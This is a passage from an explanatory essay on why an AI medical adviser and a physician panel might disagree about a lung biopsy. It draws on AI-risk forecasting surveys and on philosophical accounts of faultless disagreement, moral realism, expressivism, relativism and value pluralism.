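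People with very different beliefs about a risk can still give the same advice. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. By the threshold formula, someone would act on a 1% risk if they thought failing to prevent a catastrophe was more than 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution. Someone with the median sceptic's forecast of 0.12% would need a ratio above about 830. Whether the two groups disagreed about policy therefore depends on their ratios, which cannot be inferred from their forecasts.

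Some of the gap may also come from differing definitions. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the summary *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that truly represented their interests. Participants who answered that question differently could give dates centuries apart while expecting similar events. A later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, left less room for interpretation by asking about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

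Other studies suggest that such disagreements persist. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, and neither side moved the other much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts of AI progress, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

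By mid-2025, 38 of the earlier tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on them overall. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100.

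## Whether a difference in values can be a mistake

The forecasters who argued about AI risk can wait for some of their questions to resolve, but later events may not settle a difference in values. If the AI and the panel agree on the chance of cancer and on what would follow from each choice, but use error-cost ratios of 19 and 4, no later scan will show which ratio was right.

When an AI and the experts differ in values, one side may plainly be at fault. A difference in belief doesn't always involve a fault, because in the table a side is at fault if it has gone wrong in a way that people could fairly criticise, which takes more than holding a false belief.

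| | Someone is at fault | Nobody is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in belief | The AI puts the chance of cancer at 30% because it took the patient for a heavy smoker, although the file says otherwise. The panel read the file and puts it at 12%. | The AI puts the chance at 30% because it has an older scan that shows growth. The panel never received that scan and puts the chance at 12%. |
| Disagreement in attitude | Both put the chance at 12%, but the panel counts a missed cancer as less serious in patients without insurance. The AI counts it the same for everyone. | Both put the chance at 12%. The AI counts a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the panel as 4 times as bad. |

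Sharing the old scan would probably end the disagreement in the top-right cell. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) gives a harder case. Rob thinks Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark disagrees. They began with different probabilities, and each revised his correctly as information came in. Subjectivists about probability hold that the two can still disagree after sharing all their evidence without either having made a mistake. An AI and a panel could differ like this over a very rare disease. Such a difference would be harder to justify for lung nodules, because a hospital with thousands of records can count how many turned out to be cancer.

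Philosophers would dispute the label on the bottom-right cell. Whether nobody is at fault there depends on what a value judgment is.

### If there is a right answer about values

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Like other cognitivists, they take moral convictions to be beliefs, which can be true or false. A realist would say that the AI and the panel have conflicting beliefs about how much a missed cancer matters, and that at least one of those beliefs is false, just as if they disagreed about the width of the nodule.

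We can't measure how bad a missed cancer is with an instrument, but a realist can look for influences that distort moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions false beliefs about non-moral facts, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. Panel members might give missed cancers little weight relative to collapsed lungs because they see every collapsed lung but seldom hear about the patients whose cancer they missed. The AI might give missed cancers more weight because its makers feared lawsuits over them. Finding either influence would give a realist some reason to trust the other side more.

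Some moral disagreements may survive the removal of every such influence. Philosophers call these radical, and whether any exist is largely an empirical question. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich proposed one candidate, based on research by psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the higher rate of some kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Doris and colleagues found no missing fact or obvious bias that would account for the difference in attitudes toward violence. But they called their conclusion tentative, and critics doubt the evidence shows that the difference would survive careful reflection.

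Kölbel objects that the simplest form of realism treats all disagreements alike. When two people count the chairs in a room and get different numbers, they look for an error, but not when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. MacFarlane makes a similar point about jokes and food. If funniness were a wholly objective property, most of us would have to be humour-blind, as some people are colour-blind. In nearly half of the 50 medical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues tested, at most 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Unless the two options were equally good, a realist has to say that at least 30% of the physicians got each of those cases wrong.

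*Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realists can soften this result by understanding fault epistemically, as a failure in how someone forms beliefs. A physician could then reason without fault and still hold a false belief about what to do. Kölbel finds this kind of view puzzling. If the panel lacks a scan, the missing information explains how careful reasoning led it to a false belief. But if the AI and the panel have all the relevant information and neither has made a reasoning error, it is hard to see what would make one of them wrong.

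### If value judgments are attitudes

Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts. On Allan Gibbard's version, the panel's judgment is a plan to wait and the AI's is a plan to do the biopsy, so the two conflict much as attitudes do on Stevenson's account. Simon Blackburn's version, quasi-realism, also tries to justify talking as though there were moral facts, as when people say "that's true" or "I might be mistaken". A panel member who accepts quasi-realism can say that the AI's ratio is too high and mean that it is worse than hers, not just different. She judges the AI's values by her own because she has no others to judge by.

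She can also doubt her own values. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, quotes Blackburn's explanation of how this is possible. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he knows that people who lack them can form bad opinions, so he can worry that some of his own opinions come from lacking them. For example, a specialist who had never met anyone whose cancer was missed could spend an afternoon with several such patients and find that a ratio of 4 no longer seemed enough. In practice, the hospital would make much the same checks a realist would recommend.

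Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this account fails for fundamental mistakes. He calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through any change they would regard as an improvement. Suppose the panel thinks its ratio is stable. If worrying about being mistaken means worrying that some improvement would change one's mind, the panel cannot coherently worry that its ratio is mistaken. Yet it can think that the AI's ratio is both stable and mistaken. The panel would then have a guarantee against fundamental error that it denies to the AI, which seems smug.

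Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that a person would regard as improvements. Ridge accepts this but objects that Blackburn never explains what it is to judge that one might be fundamentally mistaken. On Ridge's account, "might" concerns what any acceptable standard for forming beliefs would permit, given the evidence. He also argues that Egan's challenge confuses what *would* change a person's mind with what *could*. If he is right, the panel can believe that nothing would change its mind and still allow that it might be wrong.

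If the AI keeps its ratio of 19 through every argument a tester gives it, realists and expressivists can agree that this shows the ratio is stable but does not show that it is right. Knowing that the ratio is stable helps the tester predict the AI's recommendations.

### If both sides can be right

Relativists can say that the AI and the panel are both right. Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short argument that there are none. Applied to the claim that this patient ought to have a biopsy, it goes like this:

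1. If the patient ought to have a biopsy, what the panel believes is not true.
2. If it is not the case that the patient ought to have one, what the AI believes is not true.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. So either the AI or the panel has made a mistake.

This argument doesn't depend on biopsies, so it seems to rule out faultless disagreement about anything, including sardines. Expressivists can't avoid this conclusion by dropping the word "true". Someone who thinks that waiting is right must also think that judging otherwise is a mistake, so an expressivist on the panel who favours waiting cannot call the AI faultless.

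One proposal is that the two sides mean different things by "ought". If the panel means "ought by the panel's standards", both reports could be true. Kölbel objects that this misdescribes what people believe. Suppose he thinks on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and by Wednesday thinks that Monday's belief was false. If on Monday he had believed only that he preferred Matisse, that belief would still be true.

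Kölbel's solution is to change step 3. He says it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective, so people with different perspectives can hold opposite beliefs without a mistake. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, develops the related idea that the truth of a claim may vary with the context in which someone assesses it. On this view, a nurse who shares the panel's ratio can read both reports and correctly say that the AI is wrong, while a nurse who shares the AI's ratio can correctly say that the panel is wrong. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that the theories meant to improve on the "different meanings" account succeed.

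On Kölbel's view, evidence can still expose mistakes. In his example, Bob may think Grace Kelly prettier than another film star, Mai Zetterling, only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. He would then be wrong by his own standards, and a photograph could correct him. A specialist might similarly have forgotten how ill a collapsed lung makes a patient. But *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to revise its view. If the panel has made no such mistake, it would not have to revise its view on learning that the AI disagrees.

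A hospital that treated every difference in ratios as faultless might stop asking for reasons, and might then never learn that the AI's ratio rested on a mistaken belief about how fast such cancers spread. The philosopher Huw Price holds that people argue partly because they assume that one of them must be wrong, and that arguing is how they pool what they know. Kölbel accepts this for many subjects and wants to allow faultless disagreement only for some.

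Kölbel treats taste as discretionary because someone who believes sardines are tasty should normally be inclined to eat them, and whether that inclination makes sense depends on the person's own constitution. Two patients can therefore differ, without fault, over whether a biopsy is worth the discomfort. But the AI and the panel are advising someone else. The patient's constitution and wishes should matter, and these are the same whoever gives the advice, so Kölbel's argument gives better support for letting patients choose than for the relativist's view that both advisers are right.

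### Whether wanting something is believing it good

The table's two rows assume that beliefs and desires are separate states. David Hume held that no belief rationally requires a desire, or vice versa. If he was right, the AI could share all the panel's beliefs and still want something else without being irrational. An opponent of Hume might say that anyone who believes a biopsy would be good must, if rational, want it to the same degree. A disagreement in attitude between rational parties would then always come with a disagreement in belief.

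Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), tried to refute a precise version of this idea. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, state it as

*V*(*A*) = *C*(*Å*),

where *V*(*A*) is how desirable a rational person finds *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, *C* is the person's degree of belief, and *Å* is a proposition such as "*A* is good". A doctor who is 60% confident that a biopsy would be good should therefore desire it to degree 0.6.

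In the decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of the biopsy is an average over the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each is if the biopsy takes place. Learning that it will take place therefore does not change its desirability. So if the equation holds both before and after she learns this, her confidence that the biopsy is good must also stay the same, which means *C*(*Å*) must equal *C*(*Å* given *A*).

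Other news can break that equality. Suppose the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the biopsy will go ahead, and is 60% confident that it would be good in either case. She then learns that 80% of the biopsies this hospital cancels would have been good. Her overall confidence that the biopsy would be good rises to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%. But its desirability stays at 0.6, because the news concerns only biopsies that do not take place, so the two are no longer equal.

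Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's argument is unsound, but says that most critics accept it and dispute how much it shows. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies to Lewis that a rational person's desire for a thing should match how good they expect it to be, rather than how likely it is to be good. A doctor who thinks the biopsy is equally likely to have a goodness of 0.2 or 1 would desire it to degree 0.6. Broome's version is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept it.

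Hájek and Pettit offer another way around Lewis's proof. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, *Å* changes as the agent's beliefs change, and the proof no longer works. But then, when the AI calls the biopsy good and the panel denies it, they may not be contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds will treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake somewhere. Panel members can assume this similarity more safely with each other than with an AI.

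Lewis's argument therefore does not show that values cannot be mistaken, and he said he was defending Hume against only "one sort of opponent". A realist who accepts Broome's view can treat the AI's ratio of 19 as a belief about how bad the two errors are. The analyst could still combine one side's probability with the other's ratio to see which difference matters. The realist would add only that if the two sides agree on the facts and their ratios still differ, at least one side is wrong.

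### Consistency as evidence

Consistency might help show which side is wrong, if either is. Suppose the AI uses a ratio of 19 for every organ, while the panel uses 4 for lung nodules and 19 for breast lumps. In an empirical field, that inconsistency would count against the panel if it were left unexplained.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has said that true things fit together in a "web of truth" and lies do not. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) explains how this could help a language model. A model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris, even if it has never read that. It could also, in principle, reject a false claim because the claim conflicts with everything else it has learned.

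Queloz doubts that truths about values fit together in this way. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are several distinct values, which often conflict, and that no common unit or general ranking settles the conflicts. For example, it may be honest to tell a friend something but kinder to keep quiet. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and people lose confidence in both until they find the error. Queloz argues that a person can reasonably keep two conflicting beliefs about values and decide which value matters more in a particular case. They may still regret neglecting the other value, or have reason to apologise.

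If Queloz is right, an AI cannot rely on consistency to fill the gaps in what it has learned about values, and removing conflicting judgments from its training data could make its picture of human values less accurate. Queloz allows that science is not perfectly unified either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models, each suited to its own domain. But those models all describe one material world, and Queloz sees nothing comparable underlying ethics.

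Others treat a conflict between values as a sign of error. On a Kantian view, nobody can be obliged to do something they cannot do, so when two obligations conflict, one of them was only apparent. Utilitarians usually measure everything by a single value, such as satisfied preferences, so they can settle apparent conflicts by calculation. The psychologist Joshua Greene says that people need to make their values "clear and consistent" before putting them into machines. The philosopher David Brink explains moral disagreement by shortcomings that include too little systematic reflection.

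Queloz's examples do not quite show that truths about values contradict one another. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason to keep quiet" are consistent, just as a wind can push a boat west while a current pushes it east. His argument better supports a weaker claim, that no general rule determines how such reasons combine. If that claim is true, an AI cannot infer the right answer in one case from the right answers in others. But it would not follow that a patient both ought and ought not to have a biopsy, all things considered.

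Pluralism doesn't excuse every inconsistency either. Suppose the panel agrees that missing a lung cancer is exactly as bad as missing a breast cancer, and that the two biopsies are equally safe and unpleasant. With its two ratios, it orders lung biopsies above a 20% chance of cancer and breast biopsies above 5%. This policy is a mistake by the panel's own values, because if it skipped breast biopsies for 100 patients with a 6% chance and ordered lung biopsies for 100 patients with a 19% chance, it would expect to find 19 cancers instead of 6 with the same number of biopsies.

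The panel may have a good reason to use different ratios for lung and breast biopsies. A needle can collapse a lung, so a needless lung biopsy is worse than a needless breast biopsy. The AI's uniform ratio would then be more consistent only because it left out that danger. An analyst who notices an inconsistency should therefore ask how the cases differ before treating it as evidence of error.

Even when nobody has left anything out, the right answer may not be the same for every patient. Queloz cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par". Neither is better overall, but they are not equal in a way that makes a coin flip reasonable, so the person choosing has to decide which considerations matter more to them. If the biopsy and waiting are on a par, a patient who chooses the biopsy need not think that everyone in the same position should. It would then be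 a mistake for either the AI or the panel to tell the patient that its recommendation was the only reasonable one.
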